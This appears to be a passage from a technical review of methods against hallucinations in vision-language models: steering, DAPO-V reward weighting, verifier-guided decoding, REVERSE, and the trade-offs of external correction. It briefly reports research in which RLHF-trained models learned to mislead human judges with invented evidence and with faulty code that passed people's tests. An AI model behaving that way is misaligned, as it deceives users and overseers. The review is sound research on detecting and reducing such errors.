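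Pang and colleagues' statements are probably less prone to this problem because each false statement has exactly one wrong word. But as far as the paper describes, the true statements are not corrected copies of the false ones, so differences in subject or wording could still affect the direction.

*Steer Where It Matters* (2026) warns that applying the same change everywhere can also disturb many words that need no correction. This matters more in a long description than in a one-word answer. Pang and colleagues' method does not choose which words to steer. *Revis* (2026) found that a simple steering direction for vision-language models also contained the model's language habits, and that performance fell quickly once the steering strength passed 0.5. Separating out the language habits reduced hallucinations without the same loss of general reasoning.

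Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, tested six methods that act while the model runs. Two of them, AFTER and CEI, change the model's internal states. Methods that made models mention fewer false objects usually made them mention fewer real ones too. AFTER had the lowest hallucination rate on AMBER but also reduced coverage of real objects. The trade-off is not inevitable, because CEI reduced false objects in a caption test without losing real ones. Gains transferred poorly to other visual tasks. Only two of the 18 combinations of method and model improved by more than a percentage point on fine-grained perception, which covers the kind of detail that many elusive errors involve.

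A steered model might therefore avoid calling a fibreglass boat wooden by no longer mentioning what boats are made of. This wouldn't matter to the owner of a holiday album, but an insurer who needs to know the material would have to look at the photograph.

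## Training a model with a penalty on errors that people miss

*More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (Pang et al., November 2026) presents DAPO-V, a method that changes a model's weights, whereas steering leaves them unchanged. DAPO-V trains a vision-language model to answer correctly and penalizes wrong answers, with a larger penalty for errors that more people missed.

### Training on right and wrong answers

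DAPO-V extends DAPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model tries answers, gets a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to give the kinds of answers that earned more. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and two universities, describes the original method and tests it on mathematics problems. The model writes 16 answers to a problem, and a program gives each right answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer a reward of −1. If four of the 16 are right, the average reward is −0.5, so the right answers are 1.5 above average and the wrong ones 0.5 below. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the right answers and lowers it for those in the wrong answers. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, the rewards are equal and the model can't learn from comparing them, so DAPO discards the problem.

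This reward treats all wrong answers alike, no matter how many readers would notice the error. A model could therefore raise its reward mostly by eliminating errors that people would have caught.

### The ITHV dataset

To train a model against the errors people miss, Pang and colleagues had to identify those errors. Their new dataset, ITHV (the Image-Text Hallucination Verifiability Dataset), has 2,728 items: 1,114 with obvious hallucinations, 715 with elusive ones and 899 with none. The photographs come from the AMBER and RealWorldQA datasets. The tasks are judging whether a statement matches the image, answering multiple-choice or short-answer questions, and making corrections.

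Sixty-five volunteers checked the source items. Five people checked each item, with 20 seconds per item. The thresholds for "obvious" and "elusive" are the same as in the steering experiments. Moving the 12-second response-time threshold to anywhere from 8 to 16 seconds would have changed fewer than 5% of the labels.

The obvious and elusive errors in ITHV involve very similar mixes of claim types, which does not fit Pang and colleagues' first account of elusive errors as mostly subtle details. For one photograph of a boy and a goose, all the volunteers rejected a toy gun that wasn't there, but only 40% noticed that a "blue candy" was really a pacifier. Both errors are about objects, but the candy is a more plausible mistake.

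Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, found something similar when they recorded the brain activity of 27 people judging model-written sentences about photographs. The participants caught 90.9% of relation errors, 89.3% of object errors and 86.2% of attribute errors, and the differences were not statistically significant. Their brain responses to errors they missed did not differ detectably from their responses to correct words. The two studies share a researcher. Zhu and colleagues also picked sentences that clearly contained an error, which may have hidden some differences. Broad types can also combine finer ones, such as colour and material, which may both count as attributes. DAPO-V uses the human accuracy figure for each item rather than error types.

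Those figures are rough. Everyone who judged the "cloudless" sky over the boat caught the error in the steering experiments, compared with 80% in ITHV, but with five judges that is a difference of one person.

### The added penalty

Each item with a human accuracy figure *a*, the share of people who judged it correctly, gets a weight:

w = 1 − a

Pang and colleagues define the model's risk L as the average, over these items, of the weight times the chance that the model answers wrongly:

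L = average of w × P(wrong answer)

L combines the first two factors of the earlier expected-harm formula but leaves out how much harm the error would do. A developer who knew the harm from each error could presumably multiply w by it.

The aim of training is to get as many right answers as possible while keeping L at or below a budget δ. The reward that follows from this is:

- right answer: 1
- wrong answer: −(λ/p) × w

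Here p is the share of training items that have a weight, and λ is a multiplier that sets how much the risk counts. At the start of training, λ/p is 0.5.

Only 20% of people caught the false claim that the boat was wooden, so w = 0.8 and a wrong answer earns −0.5 × 0.8 = −0.4. For the claim about the sky, which 80% caught, w = 0.2 and a wrong answer earns −0.1. If the model answers the question about the wood eight times and gets four right, the average reward is 0.3, and each reward is 0.7 above or below that average. With the same record on the question about the sky, each reward is 0.55 above or below the average. The question about the wood therefore has about 27% more influence on the model, a much larger difference than Alqahtani and colleagues' severity margin allowed.

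The original DAPO would cancel this difference, because it divides each gap by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the example, the standard deviations are 0.7 and 0.55, so every answer would be 1 above or below average. Pang and colleagues leave out the division.

After each round of training, they adjust the multiplier:

new λ = λ + 0.1 × (L − δ), kept between 0 and 1

In this rule, L is a running average of the risk measured during training. If L is 0.20 and the budget is 0.10, λ rises by 0.01. If L falls below the budget, λ falls. The risk is measured before DAPO discards any questions, because otherwise the estimate would leave out those the model always gets wrong.

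The model still learns nothing from those questions. If all eight answers contain the same elusive error, they all earn the same reward and none is above average, whatever the size of the penalty. DAPO-V can make a right answer more common only if the model already gives it occasionally.

The reward also depends on another model, Qwen3.5-9B, which judges any answer that does not exactly match the reference answer. It uses the image, the question and the reference. If it does not detect a false detail, the answer still receives the full reward.

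### Accuracy on the test questions

Pang and colleagues trained the three small models they had steered. They compared DAPO-V with ordinary DAPO, which rewards only correctness, and with versions that use the human weights at a fixed strength. A fixed weight of 0.5 is equivalent to DAPO-V's starting point. The table shows percent accuracy overall, then on obvious and elusive items.

| Training | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-OneVision |
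|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.51 / 50.45 / 27.94 | 66.85 / 65.99 / 37.87 | 60.71 / 53.38 / 32.72 |
| Ordinary DAPO | 69.96 / 76.58 / 44.49 | 77.82 / 82.56 / 58.93 | 77.34 / 80.63 / 56.82 |
| Fixed weight, 0.5 | 72.25 / 78.15 / 47.06 | 78.75 / 83.33 / 60.66 | 77.38 / 80.86 / 56.99 |
| Fixed weight, 1 | 73.63 / 77.93 / 50.74 | 77.47 / 82.66 / 59.56 | 78.53 / 80.63 / 63.81 |
| DAPO-V | 72.75 / 77.70 / 54.21 | 78.30 / 82.88 / 64.71 | 79.04 / 81.98 / 65.13 |

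Ordinary training raised accuracy on elusive errors by 17 to 24 points. DAPO-V added another 5.78 to 9.72 points without losing accuracy on obvious errors. It also lowered risk by 10% to 20% compared with ordinary training. Risk was still 0.11 to 0.15 on the test questions, above the budget of 0.1 that had worked best on the validation questions, so the budget helps to lower risk during training but does not guarantee a level of risk afterwards.

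Fixed weighting did slightly better overall than DAPO-V on the two Qwen models, probably because it did better on items without an error. The paper gives no separate scores for these items, but if the test set has the same mix as the whole dataset, the table implies that the untrained models got 90% to 92% of them right. The figure was 82% to 90% after ordinary training, 81% to 87% after DAPO-V, and 86% to 88% with the better fixed weight for each Qwen model. DAPO-V therefore seems to have made the models somewhat more likely to find fault with correct content, much as steering along the elusive direction did.

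The gains on elusive items are probably real, but their size is hard to estimate. Pang and colleagues do not give the number of test questions, but most of their percentages for elusive items are multiples of 1/272, which would fit 68 questions with four answers each. A gain of 5.78 points would then be about four questions. They also report only one score per setting, and some scores are odd. For example, when they measured risk only on the questions that DAPO kept, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 55.88% on elusive items, less than with ordinary training, although the change affected only how λ moved. This suggests that scores can vary by several points between training runs for reasons unrelated to the method.

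However, removing the penalty lowered accuracy on elusive items by 7 to 12 points in all three models. Adding it to two other training algorithms, PPO and GRPO, raised LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy by 4 and 5 points. Chance is unlikely to have produced all of these results.

The improvement was much smaller for free descriptions. On CHAIR, the share of LLaVA-OneVision's descriptions with false objects fell from 29.6% to 28.8% with ordinary training and 28.2% with DAPO-V. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did slightly worse with DAPO-V than with ordinary training (31.0% against 30.4%). Pang and colleagues do not report coverage, so part of these small gains could come from descriptions that mention less. Scores on two tests of general ability stayed about the same or rose a little.

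### Which of the remaining errors people catch

Pang and colleagues also tested more directly whether people notice the errors that the trained model still makes. They collected descriptions of the same images from the original LLaVA-OneVision, a version given ordinary training and a version trained with DAPO-V. They picked 100 erroneous sentences from each version, and ten people judged whether each sentence matched its image without knowing which version it came from.

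| Version | Errors detected | Mean response time |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 70.0% | 12.39 seconds |
| Ordinary DAPO | 60.0% | 13.15 seconds |
| DAPO-V | 77.2% | 11.84 seconds |

Ordinary training made the model more accurate, but people missed 40 of every 100 remaining errors, up from 30. Training would therefore have to cut the number of errors by at least a quarter for people to miss no more in total than before. Wrong answers on the ITHV questions fell by 42%, which is more than enough, but the rate of descriptions with false objects on CHAIR barely changed.

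The simplest explanation for the drop is that training removed a larger share of the errors that are easy to catch. On the ITHV test, ordinary training cut LLaVA-OneVision's wrong answers by 58% on obvious items but only 36% on elusive ones. The remaining errors would then be harder to catch on average, even if no individual error became more convincing.

Models can also learn to be more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained text models with rewards designed to imitate human approval. They compared how often people accepted wrong answers before and after training, using only questions the model got wrong both times so that the questions stayed the same. On questions about long passages, the share of wrong answers people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. On programming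 problems, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and wrote faulty programs that passed the tests people wrote to check them.

But Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, as DAPO does, and those models misled people far less. This makes it more likely that the 10-point drop Pang and colleagues reported reflects which errors remained, but they did not compare matching errors, so the question is open.

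DAPO-V's result is harder to explain. It also removed a larger share of the obvious errors (61%) than of the elusive ones (48%), which suggests that its remaining errors should be harder to catch than the untrained model's, but people caught more of them. Perhaps free descriptions contain a different mix of errors from ITHV, or perhaps the choice of sentences affected the result.

That choice is a weak point of the study. Pang and colleagues checked the descriptions for errors themselves, so the test left out any errors too subtle for them to notice. They do not say whether they knew which version had written each description. The prompt also encouraged the model to guess at unclear details, as in the steering dataset.

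The detection rates cover only erroneous sentences, so someone who rejected every sentence would have scored 100%. To discourage this, Pang and colleagues added correct sentences, but only one for every ten erroneous ones, and they do not report how often people wrongly rejected them. Zhu and colleagues used equal numbers of correct and erroneous sentences, and their averages imply that people rejected about a fifth of the correct ones. A general habit of rejecting sentences would raise all three detection rates, so it does not easily explain the differences between them. But because of it, 77.2% may overstate how well people could tell correct sentences from erroneous ones.

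The study also covers only one of the three models, and nobody has tested whether the two Qwen models show the same pattern. The 17-point gap between DAPO-V and ordinary training is large for 100 sentences per version, but Pang and colleagues give no margin of error.

### Weights from fixed items

DAPO-V doesn't measure how noticeable the model's own errors are. Each item's weight comes from how people judged one particular text. If a short-answer question asks what the boat is made of and the model replies "glass", most people would probably catch the error, but it would get the same heavy penalty as "wood". The method therefore teaches the model to be right about things that people found hard to check, but doesn't directly teach it to make its mistakes easy to see.

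Judging the model's own errors would require people to check new answers throughout training, which would be slow and expensive, but a small model might be able to do the checking instead. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024) first trained a model only to get school mathematics problems right. Its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and people with 45 seconds per solution became worse at judging them. The researchers then rewarded the model for correct solutions that also convinced a much smaller model, which they had trained to spot wrong ones. People's judgements of the solutions improved over successive rounds, although people had taken no part in the training.

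This training reached about 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for training on correctness alone, according to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026). Kim and Lee avoid most of that loss by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution to make it easy to check. Their system scored 56.9%, almost the same as the solver's 57.0%, while a single model trained to do both scored 22.3%. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

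Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, used a single model and added a reward for checkable reasoning. Training on correctness alone made the reasoning less useful to a separate checking model on 17 of 40 tasks. The extra reward fixed this without lowering accuracy, but the checker was again a model. All three experiments also used text. A model standing in for people who look at photographs would have to miss the same things they do, so one that readily sees what a boat is made of would be a poor guide to what a reader would overlook.

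## Correcting only doubtful claims while the text is being written

Woodpecker checks an answer after the model has finished it, when several sentences may already depend on a false claim. Some newer systems run a verifier while the model is still writing. If a claim is probably unsupported, they replace it before later text can depend on it, and they leave the other claims alone.

The main example is Verifier-Guided Decoding, which Yang, Liu and colleagues presented in *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature* (July 2026). They call the objects it rewrites "high-risk", but risk here means only how likely the object is to be absent from the image, not danger to a reader.

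Errors become more common as a caption goes on. Han, Cho and Hong (2026), in *From Token Correction to Claim Admission*, counted the false objects in 1,500 captions by LLaVA-1.5. They found that 4.1% of the objects in the first sentence were false, compared with 17.9% from the fourth sentence onwards. This does not prove that early errors cause later ones, because the model also relies less on the image as its text grows.

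### Reading the model's attention

Each of the model's attention heads divides its attention between the image and the text so far, using its own set of weights that add up to 1. LLaVA-1.5-7B, the main model in the experiments, has 1,024 heads, with 32 in each of its 32 layers.

When the model names an object, Verifier-Guided Decoding records how much total attention each attention head gives to the image and how much it gives to the marker that opens the text. This marker contains no information about the scene and tends to collect attention that has no better target, so researchers call it an attention sink.

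Yang and colleagues tested how these numbers change when the visual evidence is missing. They covered 180 objects that the model had named correctly, each in its photograph, and compared the effect with covering an equally large area elsewhere. In one head, attention on the image fell from 0.264 to 0.206 and attention on the sink rose from 0.488 to 0.534. In another, attention on the sink fell by 0.127 and moved mostly to the object's name and the words just before it. They interpret the second pattern as the model continuing its sentence from language alone.

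Because heads react in opposite ways, an average over all of them hides the signal. False objects came with more sink attention in 455 heads and less in 569. The verifier therefore gives every head its own positive or negative weight:

r = σ(w · φ + b)

Here φ is a list of 2,051 numbers, two from each head plus three measures of the model's confidence. The list w holds a weight for each number, b is a constant, and σ turns the resulting sum into a score between 0 and 1, so a sum of −2 gives 0.12 and a sum of 1 gives 0.73. Yang and colleagues fitted the weights on more than 4,000 objects from LLaVA's captions, using CHAIR to label each object real or false. The fitting treats real and false objects as equally important, although real ones are far more common, so the score ranks objects by how doubtful they are but is not a literal probability.

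### Why confidence is a poor signal

Common word patterns can make a false word very probable, like the fork in the early caption about a plate of broccoli. The simpler method of distrusting only words the model gave a low probability would miss such errors. LURE partly uses this method when it chooses which objects to replace.

Yang and colleagues compared the signals by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen false object gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The three confidence measures together reached about 0.70, less than the 0.794 reached by the object's type and position in the caption alone. The full verifier reached 0.935, and still reached 0.882 when the comparison covered only objects of the same type at similar positions.

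Using confidence alone to trigger the rewriting also made the output worse. In Yang and colleagues' test, the share of false objects in LLaVA's AMBER descriptions rose from 7.8% to 8.5%.

### Rollback

A simple program recognizes the name of an object as soon as the model completes it. If the score is at or below a threshold τ, the name stays. Otherwise, the system returns to the point just before the name, blocks the name and its synonyms, and lets the model continue from there.

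If the verifier flagged "fork" in the broccoli caption, the model would have to continue "broccoli and a" with something else. It might well generate "spoon", which would also be false, but the verifier would check that too. The system allows up to 40 rollbacks per caption.

Yang and colleagues chose the threshold on separate images so that a fixed share of real objects would pass. At their main setting, that share is 90%, so the verifier still flags many correct claims. If 15 of every 100 objects were false, it would flag eight or nine of the 85 real ones.

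It also checks only objects. If a boat is not made of wood but the text says "The boat is made of wood", it would find the boat in the image and leave the error in place.

### The comparison with Woodpecker

The table shows results for descriptions by LLaVA-1.5-7B, in percent. The MSCOCO columns come from CHAIR.

| System | False objects, MSCOCO | Captions with a false object, MSCOCO | False objects, AMBER | Coverage, AMBER |
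|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 15.4 | 50.0 | 7.8 | 51.0 |
| Woodpecker | 14.8 | 45.8 | 6.9 | 48.9 |
| Verifier-Guided Decoding | 9.7 | 34.8 | 4.4 | 50.8 |

Verifier-Guided Decoding reduced the share of false objects by 37% on MSCOCO and 44% on AMBER, and coverage hardly changed. Since the verifier flags about a tenth of the real objects, the rewritten text probably mentions other real objects instead. Woodpecker reduced the share of false objects on MSCOCO by only 4% and lost two points of coverage, so it seems to have removed some real objects along with the false ones.

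These tests of Woodpecker on free text are much larger than the original one, in which GPT-4V rated ten descriptions per model. But Yang and colleagues copied Woodpecker's scores from *Generate, but Verify*, the 2025 paper that introduced a competing system called REVERSE.

REVERSE's developers ran Woodpecker on 500 MSCOCO captions, with no randomness in the model's word choice. They do not say which detector, question-answering model or corrector they used. They took the AMBER scores and both sets of scores for the uncorrected model from earlier research. The scores of 15.4 and 14.8 therefore come from two research groups' experiments, and such a small gap could be due to differences in setup.

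REVERSE's developers ran LLaVA-MORE, a version of LLaVA with a newer language model, both with and without Woodpecker, which allows a cleaner comparison. With Woodpecker, the share of false objects fell from 14.4% to 14.3% on MSCOCO and from 7.8% to 7.4% on AMBER, where coverage also fell from 53.1% to 50.7%. Woodpecker therefore probably does have only a small effect on false objects, at least with the components used in these tests.

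REVERSE's developers blame Woodpecker's single round of correction, which they think often cannot repair a poor first answer, but they did not test this explanation. Another possibility is that the detector confirms objects that are not there. *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that Woodpecker filtered out few of the false claims about 100 images, partly for this reason.

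The comparison also leaves out counting and colour, where Woodpecker did best, because both CHAIR and AMBER's coverage score measure only which objects a description mentions. If Woodpecker changed "a tire" to "two tires", a correction Verifier-Guided Decoding would never make, none of the numbers in the table would improve.

Another of Woodpecker's scores may reflect how the pipeline was run. *Generate, but Verify* reports an MME total of 366.7 for LLaVA-1.5 with Woodpecker and 648.3 without it. Yin and colleagues had turned each short answer into a full claim before correcting it. If the later test skipped that step, the pipeline had almost nothing to extract from a bare "Yes".

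The MSCOCO results for Verifier-Guided Decoding are weaker evidence than the AMBER results, because CHAIR both labelled the verifier's training examples and scored the MSCOCO output, while AMBER has separate annotations. Yang and colleagues also tested the same verifier on 4,500 images from another collection, NoCaps, using verified labels of what each image does and does not contain. The share of captions that mentioned an object known to be absent fell from 8.9% to 7.9%, a relative reduction of 11%. This was statistically clear but much smaller than in the other tests. The NoCaps captions averaged only 12 words, compared with about 100 on MSCOCO, so errors had less chance to build up.

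### REVERSE: a model trained to mark its own doubts

REVERSE also goes back during writing, but it trains the model to act as its own verifier. The model learns three extra markers. One opens a phrase, one closes a phrase that the image supports, and one closes a phrase that the image does not support.

The training data pairs correct answers with false variants. For example, the back of a bus "features an advertisement" in the correct answer and "a window" in the false variant. The model learns to put the doubtful marker after "a window", but the training skips the words of the false phrase so that the model does not learn to write them. The dataset has 1.3 million samples, and training LLaVA-1.5-7B on it took 24 hours on eight high-end graphics processors.

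While the finished model writes, the system monitors the probability of the doubtful marker. In *Generate, but Verify*'s example, that probability reaches 0.87 after "a window", so the system returns to the last phrase the model marked as supported and tries again. It makes the word choice more random and adds a hint listing the suspect phrase to the prompt. After ten failures, it goes back to the previous punctuation mark. After 50 failed attempts in total, it stops and returns the answer with a notice that it found an error it could not correct. The developers did not test whether this notice helps readers.

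On MSCOCO, REVERSE lowered LLaVA's share of false objects from 15.4% to 10.3%. The 95% confidence interval (8.9% to 11.7%) includes Verifier-Guided Decoding's 9.7%, so neither system is clearly better there. On AMBER, REVERSE left more false objects than Verifier-Guided Decoding (6.0% against 4.4%) but had slightly higher coverage (52.2% against 50.8%). In an ablation on AMBER, the training alone lowered the share of false objects from 7.8% to 7.2%, and going back to rewrite produced the larger drop, from 7.2% to 6.0%.

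REVERSE can cover more kinds of error than Verifier-Guided Decoding because its phrases can include colours, materials and numbers. But the language model that wrote many of the false variants was instructed to choose replacements that look clearly different from the original. People probably notice such errors easily too. REVERSE may therefore have learned less about errors like the wooden boat, and its tests do not separate obvious errors from elusive ones.

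It did not help with yes/no questions, where rewriting has only one word to work on.

### What a stricter threshold costs

Developers can adjust how readily both systems intervene. *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models*, which also proposes an adjustable score, criticizes Woodpecker for offering only a match or no match. This criticism is a little unfair, since developers could adjust the confidence thresholds of Woodpecker's detector.

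The next table gives AMBER results in percent. The percentages in the first column are the share of real objects the threshold was set to let through.

| Model and setting | False objects | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, uncorrected | 7.8 | 51.0 |
| Verifier-Guided Decoding, 98% | 7.5 | 52.5 |
| Verifier-Guided Decoding, 90% | 4.4 | 50.8 |
| Verifier-Guided Decoding, 70% | 2.8 | 38.2 |
| REVERSE, usual threshold | 6.0 | 52.2 |
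| REVERSE, ten times stricter | 4.0 | 26.9 |
| Qwen2-VL, uncorrected | 7.4 | 68.4 |
| Verifier-Guided Decoding, 90% | 1.9 | 55.6 |
| Verifier-Guided Decoding, 70% | 1.8 | 40.4 |

For LLaVA, the 90% setting removes many errors with almost no loss of coverage. The 70% setting removes a few more, but a description that mentioned ten of an image's 20 objects would then mention fewer than eight. REVERSE's stricter setting cuts coverage by almost half.

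Not every model improves without losing coverage. Qwen2-VL, a newer model that describes more of each image to begin with, lost about 13 points of coverage at the 90% setting. Moving from 90% to 70% reduced coverage by another 15 points and lowered the share of false objects by only 0.1. A developer would have to measure this trade-off separately for each model.

A lower share of false objects does not always mean a shorter text, either. At the 70% setting, LLaVA's MSCOCO captions averaged 104.5 words, slightly more than the 101.2 without correction. If they also mentioned fewer objects, as on AMBER, they must have included more of something else, perhaps claims about colours, materials or mood. The verifier does not check those claims and CHAIR does not count them, so correction may have replaced some false objects with errors that neither detects.

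OWL, a method that redirects attention throughout the answer, matched Verifier-Guided Decoding's 4.4% rate of false objects on AMBER. But its coverage was only 34.9%, and its MSCOCO captions averaged 69 words.

A stricter threshold also made REVERSE more cautious in answering questions. On HaloQuest, a set of questions designed to provoke hallucinations, the original LLaVA correctly handled 10.7% of the questions that gave too little information to answer. REVERSE raised this to 26.9%, and to 58.8% with the stricter threshold. On answerable but visually difficult questions, accuracy fell from 39.5% to 31.5% with REVERSE, and to 18.7% with the stricter threshold. Part of the gain may come from an extra prompt. When REVERSE returned a blank answer, its developers asked the model again and told it to point out false premises or missing information.

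Whether removing an error justifies losing an object depends on what the objects are. A developer could in principle set a stricter threshold for objects that would be dangerous to invent and a looser one for objects that a reader must not miss, but Yang and colleagues used one threshold for all of them.

Running time is a smaller obstacle. Verifier-Guided Decoding took 1.61 times as long as ordinary decoding (2.73 seconds per caption, compared with 1.69). At the 90% setting, 85% of the NoCaps captions needed no rollback. REVERSE generated about three times as many tokens when it could make up to 50 attempts.

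### Claim admission

Han and colleagues published a simpler method in October 2026 that shortens captions without rewriting them. After the model writes a complete caption, the system checks it sentence by sentence and cuts it off at the first sentence with too little support from the image. It acts later than the two rollback systems, but like them it aims to keep doubtful claims from supporting further ones.

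To measure support, the system calculates how probable the model finds the sentence with the real image and with a blank input in its place:

E = average log p(token | image) − average log p(token | blank input)

If the model would have written the sentence even without the image, the two averages are similar and E is close to zero. For LLaVA-1.5, a sentence needs an E of at least 0.25 to stay in the caption, which means that the image must make its tokens about 28% more probable on average. The first sentence always stays so that the caption is never empty.

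E is an average, so a sentence with one false object among several real ones could still pass. A true sentence could also fail if it is predictable.

The share of LLaVA's captions with a false object fell from 21.9% to 10.9%, and the share of false objects fell from 7.1% to 5.8%. These captions were much shorter than those in the other MSCOCO tests, so the scores can't be compared with the 15.4% above. The method took 1.49 times as long as ordinary decoding.

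But much of this improvement comes from cutting text. The system shortened 92% of the captions and kept an average of 1.46 sentences out of 3.33. Since later sentences contain more errors, even cutting at random would help. Han and colleagues found a false object in 6.67% of first sentences and 10.47% of second ones, counting only sentences that mention objects. Suppose a program kept the first sentence of every caption and the second sentence of a random 46%. It would keep the same amount of text, and the share of captions with a false object would be at most about

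6.67% + 0.46 × 10.47% ≈ 11.5%

That is very close to claim admission's 10.9%. Han and colleagues did not compare their method with a cut of this kind, so it is unclear how much the check against the image adds.

They argue that quality did not suffer, because the captions scored higher on four measures of similarity to captions written by people. But those human captions are short, so cutting a long caption makes it more similar to them. The paper does not report coverage.

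## What external verifiers miss and what they damage

Correcting every claim that fails a check makes sense only if the verifier is reliable enough to override the model's output. An unreliable verifier can leave false claims in place (omissions) or cause the corrector to make true claims false (miscorrections). Most test scores combine the two, so a verifier can score well and still cause many miscorrections.

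### Failures at each stage

Woodpecker skips tentative claims, so a model that hedges more gets fewer of its claims checked. For example, if a model writes, "A man in a helmet stands to the left of a motorcycle, perhaps waiting for a friend," Woodpecker would probably never check whether he is waiting for a friend.

The next stage may lose another claim, because the language model that writes the questions might include one about the helmet's colour but none about where the man is standing.

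A missed object is more serious than a missing question. If the detector misses a small helmet, Woodpecker records "There is no helmet" without marking the result as doubtful, and the corrector may then remove a real object. Patil and colleagues name undetected objects as the main limitation of RelCheck because, without a box, the pipeline has no evidence about an object's position or attributes, so false claims about them can survive.

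The detector can also report objects that are not in the image, which leaves false claims about them uncorrected. In the test on 100 images in *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models*, Woodpecker caught 59.1% of the false claims, and only 41% of the final descriptions were free of errors. Even with perfect detection, the model that answers the attribute questions may be wrong, as BLIP-2 often was about position.

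Finally, the corrector can fail to use correct evidence. Of the 60 position questions in MME, RelCheck got eight wrong that the Woodpecker-style system got right. According to Patil and colleagues, RelCheck's geometry program had identified the correct relation in all eight, but GPT-5.4 failed to apply it because other evidence conflicted with it. A better detector would not have fixed these errors. RelCheck got 45 of the 60 questions right and would have got 53 if the corrector had followed the program in all eight.

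These losses compound. If each of the five stages handled 90% of errors properly, and failures at different stages were unrelated, the pipeline would fix only 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of the errors. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) uses a similar calculation with two factors, detection and repair. In its test on molecular formulas, 22% of the claims were wrong at first. The verifier flagged 82% of those, and rewriting repaired 97% of the flagged ones, so the system fixed about 80% of the errors. That should leave 4.5% of all claims wrong, close to the roughly 4% observed. The verifier had missed almost all of the remaining errors.

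### The break-even point

Whether correction helps overall depends on three quantities. Let *p* be the share of answers that are wrong at first, *c* the chance that the pipeline fixes a wrong answer, and *d* the chance that it spoils a right one. The right answers at the end are the right ones it left alone plus the wrong ones it fixed:

accuracy after = (1 − p)(1 − d) + pc

Accuracy before correction was 1 − p. Subtracting it gives

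change in accuracy = pc − (1 − p)d

Correction therefore helps only if pc is greater than (1 − p)d, which is the same as

p > d / (c + d)

Suppose a pipeline fixes 40% of wrong answers and spoils 4% of right ones. The table shows what it would do to 1,000 answers from a weak model and 1,000 from a strong one.

| | Weak model (50% wrong) | Strong model (5% wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers fixed | 200 of 500 | 20 of 50 |
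| Right answers spoiled | 20 of 500 | 38 of 950 |
| Net change | +180 | −18 |
| Accuracy | 50% → 68% | 95% → 93.2% |

The pipeline is the same in both columns, but it makes the strong model less accurate because that model has many more right answers to spoil. The break-even error rate is 0.04/0.44, or about 9%, so this pipeline helps only models that are wrong more often than that.

These rates are realistic for a good verifier. *BiVerify* (2026), a paper on self-correction in mathematics, reports that its method corrected 40.3% of wrong answers and made 4.1% of right answers wrong. More than half of the answers were wrong at first, so accuracy rose by 20 percentage points.

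*Correction and Corruption* (2026) states the same break-even condition and notes that it becomes strict for accurate models. For a model that is right 95% of the time, even a pipeline that fixed every error would do net harm if it also changed more than one in 19 right answers to wrong ones.

In the same paper, Llama 3.2 answered 83.8% of 500 questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 67.4% when it received worked solutions from a Mistral model. The solutions helped it fix 32 of its 81 wrong answers, but it also abandoned 114 of its 419 right ones. Llama's solutions raised the Mistral model's accuracy from 34.6% to 85.2%. A model runs the same risk of accepting bad advice from a verifier, although a verifier's finding is not quite the same as a worked solution.

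In practice, *c* and *d* vary from model to model. The errors a strong model still makes are probably harder to fix, which would make correction even less worthwhile. The formula also gives every error the same weight, however much harm it does.

### A possible ceiling on POPE

Woodpecker's results on POPE's yes/no questions suggest where its own break-even point might be. Yin and colleagues used 50 images and 300 questions in each setting. The table gives percentages before and after correction in the random setting. Recall is the share of objects present that the model confirmed.

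| Model | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 54.67 → 85.33 | 34.67 → 77.33 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 62.00 → 86.33 | 94.67 → 78.00 |
| Otter | 72.33 → 86.67 | 91.33 → 78.67 |
| LLaVA | 86.00 → 87.67 | 84.00 → 78.67 |

The models started 31 points apart in accuracy and finished within about two points of each other. The range in recall shrank even more, from 60 points to just over one. Three of the four models lost recall, including LLaVA, the best of them.

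Correction slightly improved LLaVA's accuracy but also introduced errors. The percentages imply that the model gave 13 fewer false "yes" answers after correction but also confirmed eight fewer objects that were present, a net gain of five correct answers out of 300.

The simplest explanation is that correction mostly replaced the models' answers with the detector's. If the final answer depended only on the detector, wrong answers would become right as often as right answers stayed right, so *c* would equal 1 − *d*. Accuracy after correction would then be 1 − *d*, whatever the model's original accuracy. The detector's accuracy would therefore limit weak and strong models alike.

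The real results come close to this. A straight line fitted to the four pairs of accuracy scores implies that Woodpecker fixed about 82% of wrong answers and spoiled about 11% of right ones. At those rates, correction would lower the accuracy of any model that starts above about 88%. These estimates are rough because they assume the same rates for all four models. In the two harder settings, the corrected scores ranged from 80.67% to 84.33%, and LLaVA went from the highest score to the lowest in both.

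Patil and colleagues found almost the same limit when they rebuilt Woodpecker with newer language models but kept Grounding DINO as the detector. Accuracy in POPE's random setting rose from 72.3% to 87.2%, while recall fell from 98.2% to 79.2%. RelCheck's additional evidence raised recall only to 79.6%. Recall was identical in all three POPE settings, but these share the same "yes" questions, so the matching results are not independent confirmations.

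The claim that the detector sets the ceiling is still an inference, based on the detector being the main visual component the two experiments share. Neither group tried a different detector on POPE.

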